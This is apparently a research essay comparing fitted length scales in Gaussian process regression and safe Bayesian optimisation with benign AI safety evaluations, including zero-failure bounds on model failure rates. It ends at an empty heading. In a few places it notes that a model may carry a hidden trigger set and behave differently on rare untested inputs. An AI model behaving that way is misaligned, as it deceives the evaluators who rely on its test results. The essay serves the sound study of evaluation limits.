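# Do Benign Evaluations Understate How Much AI Behaviour Varies? A Comparison with Fitted Length Scales

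## How a fitted length scale resembles a benign AI evaluation

Developers and outside testers evaluate an AI system by running it on a sample of inputs and recording what it does. The sample is a tiny share of the inputs the system will meet in use, so drawing a conclusion about safety in use requires assuming that the system will behave on untested inputs much as it did on similar tested ones. This smoothness assumption matters most after a benign evaluation, which is a test on ordinary, non-adversarial inputs that produces few or no failures.

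Statisticians have long made the same premise explicit. In Gaussian process regression, which predicts a function's value at unmeasured points, the analyst chooses a number called the length scale to describe how quickly the function tends to vary, often by estimating it from the measurements. Every error bar depends on that number. If all the measurements come from a region where the function varies little, the estimated length scale can be too long and the error bars elsewhere too narrow. Whether AI evaluators make the same mistake is an open question, and no published work appears to set out the whole comparison. The statistics that follow are textbook material, but the comparison with AI testing is an inference.

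### Gaussian processes and the length scale

Suppose an engineer can measure some quantity f at any setting x, but each measurement is expensive, so she has only a few and wants to know f at other settings. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any measurement it covers many candidate curves, and each measurement rules out the curves that miss it. At any unmeasured point, the average of the remaining curves is the prediction and their spread is the predictive uncertainty. A line of matrix algebra gives both, because the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution.

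The engineer's assumptions about f enter through the kernel, the rule for how strongly the values at two inputs go together. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Covariance Functions*, a chapter of their standard textbook on the method, start from the premise that inputs close to each other probably have similar outputs, and point out that the kernel is what defines "close". Probably the most widely used kernel is the squared exponential,

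k(r) = exp(−r² / 2l²),

where r is the distance between two inputs and l is the length scale. Informally, l is how far one must move before the function can change much. More exactly, a random curve from this kernel crosses zero on its way up 1/(2πl) times per unit of distance on average. That is once every 6.3 units for l = 1 and once every 1.6 units for l = 0.25.

One measurement is enough to show what l does. Let the measurement be free of noise, and let f have mean 0 and variance 1 before it. The general formula for predictive variance, which Rasmussen and Williams derive in *Regression*, an earlier chapter of the same book, then shrinks to 1 − k(r)². So the standard deviation at distance r is

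√(1 − exp(−r² / l²)).

At r = 0.5 this is about 0.47 for l = 1 and about 0.99 for l = 0.25, compared with 1 if there were no measurement. So under the short length scale, the engineer has learned almost nothing about a point half a unit away.

The difference is clearer if f is a safety margin, with failure below zero, and the engineer has measured a comfortable 2. Half a unit away, l = 1 gives a prediction of 1.76 with a standard deviation of 0.47, so the chance of failure is about 1 in 11,000. With l = 0.25, the prediction is 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.99, and the chance of failure is 39%. The measurement is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from l.

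The value she measured changed the prediction but not the standard deviation. In Gaussian process regression with a fixed kernel, the error bars depend on where the analyst measures, not on what she finds, so a hundred alarming results narrow them as much as a hundred reassuring ones at the same points. Reassuring results can narrow the error bars further only if the analyst uses them to set the kernel's parameters, as analysts often do.

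### Fitting the length scale

The usual way to fit l is maximum likelihood, which chooses the value that makes the observed data most probable. *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) splits the logarithm of that probability into a term for how well the model fits the data and a penalty for complexity. A very short length scale can fit almost any data nearly exactly, but it spreads its probability over so many possible data sets that the observed data have low probability, so maximum likelihood does not choose it.

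Fitting the length scale works well when the data contain the variation that matters. In an example in *Regression*, the data come from a process with length scale l = 1 and a noise level of 0.1. Fixing l at 3 raises the best-fitting noise level to 0.89, because the curve varies too slowly to follow the wiggles and they have to be counted as noise. Fixing l at 0.3 reduces the fitted noise to almost zero, and the curve bends sharply to follow small discrepancies. The likelihood is clearly higher for the true values than for either alternative.

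Flat data are another matter. Take two noise-free measurements that both return the value a, and write ρ for the correlation the kernel assigns to them. The log-likelihood is

−a² / (1 + ρ) − ½ ln(1 − ρ²) + constant.

Both terms rise as ρ approaches 1, the second without limit, so the best-scoring length scale l is infinite. Given two matching results, maximum likelihood therefore yields a constant function with no uncertainty anywhere. No sensible analyst would accept that from two points, and real fits include noise and a cap on l. But more noise-free readings of the same value would also push l towards infinity.

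The squared exponential kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference between two inputs and not on where they lie. A length scale l fitted to data in one corner of the input space therefore applies everywhere else, even far from the data. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, lists stationarity as one of the method's two serious practical problems, along with the amount of computation it needs. One of the chapter's standard test functions is steep and bumpy near the origin and flat further out, so a single length scale describes it badly.

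Good predictions also don't guarantee good error bars. In an example from the same chapter, the kernel's overall height, a separate parameter from l, is set too low for a sine wave of amplitude 5. The predicted curve is almost perfect, but the error bars are too narrow, and the true curve runs well outside them near the edges of the range.

### Two stricter measures of roughness

A length scale describes how functions typically behave. Someone who wants a guarantee needs a limit, and the literature on safe optimisation uses two.

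The Lipschitz constant L is the largest rate at which a function's value can change per unit of distance, so |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs. If the engineer's margin of 2 is exact, every setting within 2 units is safe when L is 1, but only those within half a unit are guaranteed to be safe when L is 4. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) show in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that, for the kernel they use, the Lipschitz constant that holds with high probability depends on the typical size of the function divided by the length scale l.

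A function can be built by adding up bumps, each a copy of the kernel centred somewhere and scaled up or down. The function's RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) norm is a single number computed from the sizes of the bumps and their overlaps, and it is large when tall bumps of opposite sign have to sit close together. With l = 1, a function that equals 1 at two points half a unit apart can have a norm as low as 1.03, while one that swings from 1 to −1 over the same gap has a norm of at least 4.1. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) show in *Theoretical Perspectives* that the Gaussian process prediction is the function that best trades off this norm against misfit to the data, so the norm acts as a penalty on roughness.

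Safety guarantees often need an upper bound on the norm. In the theorem that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, the true function stays within a certain multiple of the predictive standard deviation, and the assumed bound is one of the terms in that multiple. If the bound is too low, the intervals are too narrow. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call such a bound very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. They prefer the Lipschitz constant, which an engineer can at least interpret. But estimating that constant takes measurements, and in their setting each measurement already has to be safe.

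### Data from a cautious search

They work on the same problem as SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a machine while trying never to test an unsafe one. SafeOpt starts from a few settings that the engineer already knows to be safe. At each step, it computes upper and lower limits for the unknown function and adds to the safe set any setting whose worst case is still acceptable. It then considers the safe settings that might be best or might let the safe set grow, tries the most uncertain of them, and updates the limits.

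Berkenkamp and colleagues ran a version of this on a real quadrotor drone, tuning two controller parameters over 30 experiments. The range they allowed included settings certain to cause a crash. None of the settings the algorithm tried performed below the safety threshold.

That is the desired outcome, and it also means that all 30 measurements came from the region where the drone flies acceptably. These are on-path data, meaning observations from the region that a cautious procedure visits. An analyst who estimated the drone's sensitivity from them would be using only the part of the range that the algorithm had judged safe enough to enter.

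Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the length scales at 0.05, on a range 0.7 wide, before the first flight and kept them there instead of fitting them to data. They did this because fitting such parameters to data that the model helps to select was already known to work badly, and the safety guarantee lapses if the intervals no longer contain the true function. The drawback is that someone has to choose the number from intuition about the machine.

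### Matching the terms

| Gaussian process regression | AI evaluation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt with its context: instructions, earlier conversation, available tools | Prompts have no agreed measure of distance |
| Function value | Probability or severity of failure on that input | Testers see individual outcomes, never the probability itself |
| Visited region | Evaluation distribution: the mix of inputs from which tests come | SafeOpt has to avoid failures; testers in a sandbox can go looking for them |
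| Length scale | How far evaluators assume a test result carries | Evaluators seldom state it as a number |
| Predictive uncertainty | Stated residual risk: the risk that evaluators say remains after testing | Error bars widen with distance by construction; a stated risk widens only if someone widens it |

The analogy is weakest in the first row. A kernel needs a measure of how near two inputs are. Statisticians can define kernels on strings of text, but prompts that are near by a convenient measure may not produce similar behaviour in a language model. Two prompts that differ by one word may even produce opposite behaviour. A model may also have a trigger set, a group of inputs, rare in testing, on which it behaves differently than it does everywhere else. A single length scale describes such behaviour very poorly, so "length scale" on the AI side can only be loose shorthand for how far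 from the tested inputs the results still hold.

The comparison works rather better for context. Berkenkamp and colleagues account for conditions the engineer does not control, such as battery level or weather, by multiplying a kernel over settings by a kernel over contexts. One result is then informative about another only if both their settings and their contexts are similar. Similarly, a model's good answer to a question in a plain chat window is weak evidence about how it will answer the same question at the end of a long task with access to files. Berkenkamp and colleagues concede that an adversary could always choose a context about which the algorithm knows too little, so their guarantee assumes that only contexts with at least one known safe setting occur. Evaluators make a similar assumption when they apply the results of a benign evaluation to a deployment distribution, the mix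 of inputs a system receives in use, that differs from the one they tested.

### Two kinds of variability

Language models usually pick their words by random sampling, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. This within-input variability corresponds to the noise term in Gaussian process regression, which is separate from the length scale. Only across-input variability, the difference in behaviour between one prompt and another, corresponds to a length scale.

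When the values at neighbouring points differ, the cause may be noise around a smooth function or a sharp bend in a function with little noise. *Gaussian Process Regression* warns that it can be difficult to tell which, and recommends measuring more than once at the same input.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 prompts once. One has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, while the other always fails on 10 particular prompts and never on the other 990. Each would fail about ten times, and the variance of a single outcome is the same for both, 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. That variance is all within-input for the first chatbot and all across-input for the second, where a user who needs one of the 10 bad prompts will meet a failure every time. Running each prompt repeatedly would distinguish the two chatbots.

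Running one prompt ten thousand times gives a precise estimate of its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour of concern. It doesn't reduce uncertainty about other prompts unless we assume that this probability varies smoothly from one prompt to another. A report that a model "behaves consistently" may mean that it gave the same answer on every run, or that it gave acceptable answers to many different prompts. Only the second meaning is relevant to how well the results generalise to untested prompts.

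### A question that evidence can answer

The comparison can be tested by measuring how often, and by how much, a system's failure rate on specified untested inputs exceeds the rate evaluators inferred from benign ones. Evaluators would first estimate the failure rate from the benign inputs alone, stating their uncertainty, and then measure it on inputs outside that set. If the stated uncertainty is sound, 95% intervals should miss about one time in twenty, with misses on both sides. If benign evaluations err as a length scale fitted to calm data can, the intervals should miss more often, mostly because the failure rate is higher than predicted, and the misses should get worse as the new inputs get further from the tested ones. Training might instead make behaviour so uniform that benign results predict behaviour on distant inputs and the intervals remain accurate. If testers draw their inputs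 at random from the deployment distribution, they can bound the average failure rate without a length scale, so the comparison matters only where the test and deployment distributions differ or where a few rare inputs matter more than the average.

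## Proofs and simulations on smoothness estimated from a restricted region

Researchers have used proofs, and simulations that count failures, to test whether Gaussian processes fitted to data from a calm region overestimate smoothness. A search that fits its model to its own measurements can go permanently wrong, but the length scale isn't always the parameter that causes the error. The errors also don't always make the function look too smooth, which matters for the comparison with AI evaluation.

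### A search that never finds the minimum

Expected improvement is a popular method for minimising a function that is expensive to measure. After each measurement, the algorithm calculates how much measuring each untried point would, on average, lower the minimum found so far, then measures the point where that average is largest. The average can be large because the point's predicted value is low, or because its error bar is so wide that a low value remains plausible.

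Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, analysed this method for noise-free measurements. If the analyst fixes the model's parameters beforehand, the algorithm converges on the minimum of any function with a finite RKHS norm. But analysts usually re-estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood as the data come in. Bull's Theorem 3 shows that the algorithm can then fail if the kernel has finite smoothness, as the widely used Matérn kernels do but the squared exponential does not. On some smooth, ordinary-looking functions, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, the algorithm never comes within some fixed distance of the minimum value.

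The proof builds such a function from one that equals 0 over most of the range and rises to a plateau of 1 in a small region. The algorithm searches for low values, so it measures the plateau only a finite number of times and leaves some patch of it unmeasured. The proof then adds a narrow dip in that patch, down to −1. Every earlier reading stays the same, so the algorithm chooses the same points as before and never measures the dip, which contains the new minimum.

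The algorithm stays away from the plateau because the estimated amplitude σ, the kernel's overall height, shrinks as readings accumulate. Maximum likelihood sets σ² to R²/n, where n is the number of readings and R is the RKHS norm of the smoothest function that passes through them. R cannot exceed the norm of the true function, so σ falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and every error bar shrinks with it. If the true norm is 2, σ is at most 0.2 after 100 readings and at most 0.02 after 10,000. A plateau point would have to be about 1 below its predicted value to count as an improvement, which is about 5 standard deviations after 100 readings and 50 after 10,000. Points between readings in the flat region could be improvements without differing so much from their predicted values, so the algorithm keeps measuring there.

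This argument requires only that the length scales stay between fixed limits. So Bull's theorem shows that fitting can make the error bars over an unvisited region far too narrow, but it doesn't show that a fitted length scale causes this.

Bull also repairs the algorithm by setting σ equal to R without dividing by √n, and by spreading measurements over the whole range as long as all the readings are identical. Identical readings make R zero and leave the model with no uncertainty, much like the two equal measurements that pushed the length scale to infinity. With both changes the algorithm converges again, but no single rate holds for all functions of a given norm. For some functions, R stays far below the true norm for a very long time.

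### Which estimates can only err towards smoothness

Bull's Corollary 1 states that R never falls as readings accumulate and never exceeds the true norm. Each new reading rules out some of the functions that fit the earlier ones, so the lowest norm among those left can't fall. The true function fits every reading, so its norm can't be below that minimum.

If the readings are exact, the largest slope between any two of them is also a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, because the function must somewhere be at least as steep as the line joining them. A safety argument needs an upper limit. Noise can also make the estimate too high. For example, two readings taken 0.001 apart on a flat function, with errors of 0.01 in opposite directions, give a slope of 20.

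Bull points out that no estimator of the norm can avoid the problem entirely, because a function can look arbitrarily smooth on the data and still have a spike where nobody has measured. This rules out a guarantee from data alone, but it does not establish whether a typical fit overestimates or underestimates smoothness.

The maximum-likelihood length scale can go wrong in either direction. Take f(x) = sin(πx/2), a wave that repeats every 4 units and whose steepest slope is about 1.57. Measure it at x = 1 and x = 5, and both readings are 1, so the best-scoring length scale is infinite. Measure it at x = 1 and x = 3 instead, and the readings are 1 and −1. With amplitude 1 and correlation ρ between the two points, the log-likelihood is now

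−1 / (1 − ρ) − ½ ln(1 − ρ²) + constant.

This falls steadily as ρ rises from 0, so the best-scoring length scale is zero, and the error bars have full width everywhere except at the two readings. The same wave looks perfectly flat in one fit and infinitely rough in the other. The observed slopes for the two pairs are 0 and 1, both below the true 1.57.

Two readings are an extreme case, and more data from the whole range usually help. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) cites statistical results that the maximum-likelihood length scale converges to the true one if the function is a random draw from a Gaussian process. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) describes maximum likelihood as often good enough for functions that resemble such draws.

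The bias towards smoothness appears when the function varies less where the data are than elsewhere. A stationary kernel makes such functions very improbable, because its typical draws vary at much the same rate throughout. Berkenkamp and colleagues illustrate this with a function that is almost straight except for one bump, which contains the maximum. They fitted the length scale to readings that a search had collected away from the bump. Although their prior favoured short length scales, the fitted values were well above the true one. Even when they averaged over all plausible length scales instead of picking one, the bump lay outside the error bars. They attribute this to the assumption of uniform roughness, not the method of estimation.

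For AI evaluation, it therefore matters whether a model behaves more uniformly on the tested inputs than elsewhere. If testers choose unusually tricky prompts, on which the model is more erratic than in ordinary use, the same kind of reasoning would make them too pessimistic. An evaluator who treats the largest difference in behaviour seen so far as the largest there is errs towards overestimating smoothness whatever the prompts, apart from sampling noise.

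In machine control, there is good reason to expect calm behaviour in safe regions. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) expect abrupt behaviour specifically in unsafe ones. Their example is a system whose distance from balance is multiplied by a constant a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance is about 0.00005 times its starting value if a = 0.9999, but about 22,000 times if a = 1.0001. A cautious engineer who keeps a well below 1 collects plenty of data without seeing this growth. Experiments with neural networks provide direct evidence on whether AI systems have similar boundaries.

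### A cliff just past the data

A small example shows how badly a safety margin can fail. Let f(x) = 1 − 0.1x up to x = 0.7, and let f fall from there with a slope of −20. A setting x is safe if f(x) ≥ 0. The analyst has exact readings throughout [0, 0.6] and wants to know which part of [0, 1] is safe.

The largest slope in the data is 0.1. At x = 0.6, f is 0.94, and at that slope it would take another 9.4 units to reach zero. The analyst therefore certifies all of [0, 1] as safe. But f crosses zero at 0.7 + 0.93/20, or about 0.747, so roughly a quarter of the certified range is unsafe.

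An engineer might multiply the estimated slope by 10 to be careful. That gives a slope of 1, which still certifies 0.94 units beyond the last reading, including the unsafe part. To exclude the unsafe part, the assumed slope has to be at least 0.94/0.1465, or about 6.4, which is 64 times the estimate.

More data of the same kind make the problem worse. A factor of 39 is enough if the readings stop at 0.5, but the analyst needs a factor of 200 if they run up to 0.7. The extra readings are reassuring, but they leave the estimated slope unchanged while the distance left before the drop shrinks.

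A Gaussian process fitted to only the two end readings, 1.00 at x = 0 and 0.94 at x = 0.6, does no better. With a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, its maximum-likelihood length scale is about 10, many times the width of the region that the readings cover. At x = 1 it predicts 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.003, but the true value is −5.07.

This function shows that the error has no natural limit, but because it is contrived, it can't show how often similar cases occur.

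### How often a cautious search fails when its smoothness is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only settings it has certified as safe, on 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of 10. They set each safety threshold a little below the function's average, so that every function had both safe and unsafe settings, and repeated the search 10,000 times per function with fresh noise. They also gave the algorithm a valid Lipschitz constant, 1.1 times the steepest slope of the true function.

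The versions of SafeOpt differed in how many predictive standard deviations they used as the error bar. The safety theorem requires this number to be computed from an upper bound on the norm. According to Fiedler and colleagues, all known implementations had instead used a rule-of-thumb value, such as 2.

| Error bar | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs unable to start | Final performance |
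|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Computed with norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Computed with norm bound 10 (true) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Computed with norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is how much of the possible gain over the threshold the search achieved, as a share. On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe with the fixed multiple, 1,338 with the norm bound of 2.5, and none with the true norm.

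The worst function does much worse than the average, so the failures are concentrated in particular functions. This is clearer in another of their tests, in which they fitted a Gaussian process with the correct length scale to 100 noisy readings from [0, 1] and checked error bars of two standard deviations over the wider range [−2, 2]. The true function left the error bars somewhere in 27% of runs on average, but the standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points. A spread that large is possible only if some functions left the error bars in nearly every run and others in hardly any, so an engineer who repeated the test on one function would learn little about how another would do.

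Fiedler and colleagues also gave the algorithm a wrong length scale, this time with functions from a Matérn kernel. With a length scale four times the true value, 12.57% of all runs were unsafe, even though the algorithm had the correct norm from the original kernel. For the worst function, they report 943 unsafe runs in 10,000. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function's failure rate can't be lower than the average, but both are around one in ten. With a length scale 0.2 times the true value, they report only a loss of performance.

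Two of Bull's lemmas help explain why long length scales are dangerous. For a function of one variable, making the length scale five times shorter raises the norm by at most a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Under a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, making it four times longer can raise the norm by a factor as large as a constant times 8. A norm bound that was right for the true length scale may therefore be much too low for a longer one. The longer length scale also narrows the error bars away from the data.

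In all these simulations the experimenters chose the wrong smoothness settings themselves, so the results measure how much harm a wrong setting does but not how often fitting produces one.

Ziomek and colleagues come closer to answering that second question. They ran several optimisers on the Michalewicz function, a standard test problem whose roughness varies over its range, and recorded the length scales each one used. Over ten runs, maximum likelihood tended to give length scales longer than the one that best fits the function near its optimum. They estimated that best-fitting length scale from the best 1% of 10,000 random points.

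On a one-variable function from the 2019 work of Berkenkamp and colleagues, a search that fitted the length scale by maximum likelihood kept choosing x = 1, although the maximum was at 0.3. The same approach got stuck on two materials-design problems, as did a fully Bayesian method that averages over length scales. The researchers picked these hard cases because roughness varies or the optimum is hard to find, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary problems. They do show that the error occurs in real fits, on problems that weren't built for a proof.

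### What the remedies cost

One way to avoid a bad fit is to choose the kernel and the norm bound before the first measurement instead of fitting them. The table above shows how little room for error there is in the bound. Setting it to a quarter of the true norm led to unsafe runs, and setting it to twice the true norm kept two-thirds of the runs from starting. Even the exact value stopped 30% of them. Because engineers currently cannot derive the bound, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on the bound.

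Berkenkamp and colleagues start with a guess at the length scale and divide it by a function g(t) that grows with the number of measurements t, raising the norm bound as they go. A function that fits the model at one length scale also fits it at any shorter one if the norm bound rises enough, so the model eventually includes the true function. From then on, the error bars hold with high probability. Their algorithm, A-GP-UCB, provably finds the optimum in the end without knowing the right length scale.

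How long that takes depends on g. If the first guess is four times too long, g = √t corrects it after 16 measurements and g = ln t after about 55. If the guess is 100 times too long, √t needs 10,000 measurements and ln t needs about 10⁴³. The engineer cannot tell from the run when the correction is complete, and until then the error bars may be wrong. The length scale also keeps shrinking after it passes the true value, so the algorithm continues to explore places it could safely have ignored.

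Ziomek and colleagues reduce this over-exploration. Their algorithm, LB-GP-UCB, tries several length scales and gradually adds shorter ones. It drops a length scale only when its results fall further behind the others than the theory allows for a correct one. They compare each algorithm's guaranteed limit on total loss with the limit for an optimiser given the right length scale from the start. With d input variables and T measurements, the limit is worse by a factor of the order of g(T)^d for A-GP-UCB and d · ln g(T) for LB-GP-UCB. For five variables, 250 measurements and g = √T, those factors are about 990,000 and 14, ignoring constants. On the Michalewicz function, LB-GP-UCB chose length scales close to the estimated best value, while A-GP-UCB chose ones that were too short.

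Neither algorithm is safe in SafeOpt's sense. Both detect that a function is rough by measuring it where the result might differ greatly from the prediction. That is acceptable when a bad result only lowers performance somewhat, but not when it could crash a drone.

Bull's Theorem 5 gives a simpler way to make expected improvement converge. At each step, the algorithm has a small fixed probability of measuring at a point chosen uniformly at random from the whole range. This restores convergence at nearly the best possible rate, even with maximum-likelihood parameters, which can otherwise prevent the algorithm from ever converging.

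In the cliff example, a random point from [0, 1] has a 25% chance of landing on the unsafe side. Ten such points have about a 95% chance of revealing the drop, but on average two or three of them are failures, which is far too many if each failure is a crashed drone. AI testers who work in a sandbox can often tolerate failures, so random sampling is much more practical for them, provided they can sample from the inputs that matter.

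The number of measurements needed is a harder problem. For a function of moderate smoothness (ν = 1 in Bull's notation), the error remaining after n measurements falls roughly as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of input variables. With ten variables, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many measurements. Any realistic amount of random testing can miss narrow spikes in a large space.

**Taking the safety limit from outside.** Fiedler and colleagues separate safety from the fitted model altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. It accepts a new setting x as safe if some earlier reading y, taken at x′, satisfies

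y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. The proof takes two lines. The true value at x′ is at least y − E, and between x′ and x the function can fall by at most L times the distance. If L and E are correct, every setting that LoSBO tries is certain to be safe, whereas SafeOpt can promise only a high probability.

The Gaussian process still decides which of the safe settings to try, but it doesn't affect which settings count as safe. A badly fitted length scale can therefore slow the search without making it unsafe. In the simulations on functions of norm 10, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, 0.018% of its runs failed to start, and its final performance was 90.9%. It did better than SafeOpt with the true norm, although Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it always explores well.

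With L = 20 and no noise, LoSBO applied to the cliff can move from 0.6 to 0.647, then to 0.694 and 0.740, and then up to the edge at 0.747 without crossing it. With L = 0.1, the value that the data suggest, it certifies the whole range as safe. Safety therefore depends on L, which the experimenters calculated from the true function in the simulations. No engineer can do that, but one may know a limit on L from the physics of the machine. L is a better basis for safety than an RKHS norm only in that case.

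### When a norm learned from data kept the search safe

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) provides evidence on the other side. It presents a version of SafeOpt that estimates the norm during the search, and this version corrected an assumption that would have led to unsafe measurements.

PACSBO starts from the norm of the fitted curve, which tends to be too low, and a measure of how densely the search has sampled the range. A small neural network uses these to estimate the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues train the network beforehand on random functions whose norms they know. The algorithm then generates many more random functions that pass close to the actual readings but vary freely elsewhere. The estimate should be at least the average norm of these functions plus a statistical margin. If it is still too low after a set number of functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety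 factor.

Scarce data therefore raise the estimate, whereas they lower an estimate based on the smoothest function through the readings. For a function with a true norm of 1, PACSBO required an estimate of at least 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. However, those readings came from random points across the whole range, not from a region where the function varies little.

In the most relevant test, the true norm was 2 and both algorithms were initially set up for a much smoother function. SafeOpt, with a norm bound of 0.4, took unsafe measurements. PACSBO, which started with similarly smooth random functions, raised its norm estimate and stayed safe. It also tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, an upside-down pendulum on a rotating arm, without a failure in 15 samples.

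The protection depends on an assumption about the unmeasured part of the function, namely that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the readings are few and the random functions are too tame. In the test with the norm of 2, they made the random functions so tame that, by their own account, the setting can leave the formal guarantee with little value. The correction probably came from the neural network, which had already trained on functions with known norms, so PACSBO's estimate did not rely only on data from the run. They proved that the norm estimate is high enough with a stated probability, but not that the search as a whole is safe.

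The 2025 work by Tokmak and colleagues supplies the missing safety proof. It assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. With the settings in their experiments, the theorem gives, with 99% confidence, a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, that every measurement is safe. When they tried the estimator on 200 artificial functions, its estimate was too low for only two. But they generated those functions much as the algorithm generates its random ones, and sampled them uniformly over the whole range, so the test is weak evidence of how the estimator performs on data from a restricted region.

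The algorithm also did well on problems that weren't generated from a kernel. It improved controllers in six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander in added wind, without a safety violation, while SafeOpt with a small norm bound repeatedly crashed the lander. It made 30 safe measurements on a real pendulum. Part of the improvement comes from estimating separate norms for small regions around each reading, so that rough behaviour far away doesn't make the search more cautious than necessary. This helps only if behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly within the small region. In the cliff example, a region 0.3 wide centred on x = 0.6 contains the start of the unsafe part.

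Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to having a sampling oracle, meaning access to whatever process produced the true function, and that in practice their random functions only approximate that process. This assumption reconciles their results with Bull's remark about unseen spikes. They treat a spike as improbable because few of their random functions have one, and no reading from the visited region can confirm that a spike is equally improbable in the real function.

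An AI evaluator who wanted to borrow the method would need to replace the random functions, most naturally with a set of other models that testers have already examined well beyond their benign evaluations. The evaluator would then have to assume that the new model is typical of them. A model with an unusual trigger set would violate that assumption, and no benign test would reveal the violation.

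## What theory says a failure-free AI evaluation can bound

If a model passes a random test without failures, a short calculation gives an upper limit on its failure rate, without assuming that its behaviour varies smoothly across inputs. But the limit applies only to the mix of inputs the tester drew from, and most safety claims are about some other mix.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs in the evaluation distribution. One randomly drawn test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run is an unlikely piece of luck. Setting that luck at 5% and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

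p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With any higher failure rate, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses that the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So 1,000 clean tests are still consistent with up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and bounding the rate at one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. The sizes 520 and 2,100 come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). The first is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second is the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur compared.

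Testers could easily report such a limit with every failure-free result, but few do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. One exception is *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes an evaluation protocol that wrongly admitted none of 20 components. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of wrongful admission and restricts the claim to the kinds of component sampled.

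The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is, not how likely it is that this model's failure rate falls below the bound. How much a clean run should change someone's mind also depends on which failure rates they are trying to tell apart. Kaur compares pairs of rates that differ by a factor of two. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it provides good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

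The calculation doesn't use the distance between inputs. Only the failures' total share matters, whether they are clustered in one part of the input space or scattered among millions of harmless prompts. A spike of the kind Bull warned about can still exist, but the limit on the failure rate includes any failures it causes.

### What the tests have to be like

The calculation needs other assumptions, which Zhao (2026) lists for the simplest case in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. The tests must be independent draws from one unchanging mix of inputs, the system must stay the same and start afresh for each test, and whoever judges the outputs must recognise any failure. If the judge misses half of all failures, for example, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 tests with no recorded failures doubles to 0.6%.

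Independence is often doubtful because benchmark writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt from a template will probably handle the others. Under the standard correction Kaur applies, if prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 294 independent ones. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but clustering always makes a failure-free run more likely by chance.

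*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a check of independence for 19 combinations of agent and test condition. In the worst case, dependence made the confidence intervals only about 7% too narrow. The check measured whether failures come in streaks, so the result is reassuring about streaks but doesn't rule out that similar tasks fail together.

Repeated runs of one prompt are independent, but they bound only that prompt's elicitation probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same statistics to such runs. A thousand runs with no harmful output limit the probability to about 0.3%, or 0.37% under the paper's two-sided convention. The probability also depends on the sampling settings. In the paper's example, a prompt produced no harmful outputs at one randomness setting and four at a higher one.

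Published results sometimes mix the two kinds of count. Kaur points to the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Because the testers sampled five responses per prompt, readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses.

### Carrying the result to other inputs

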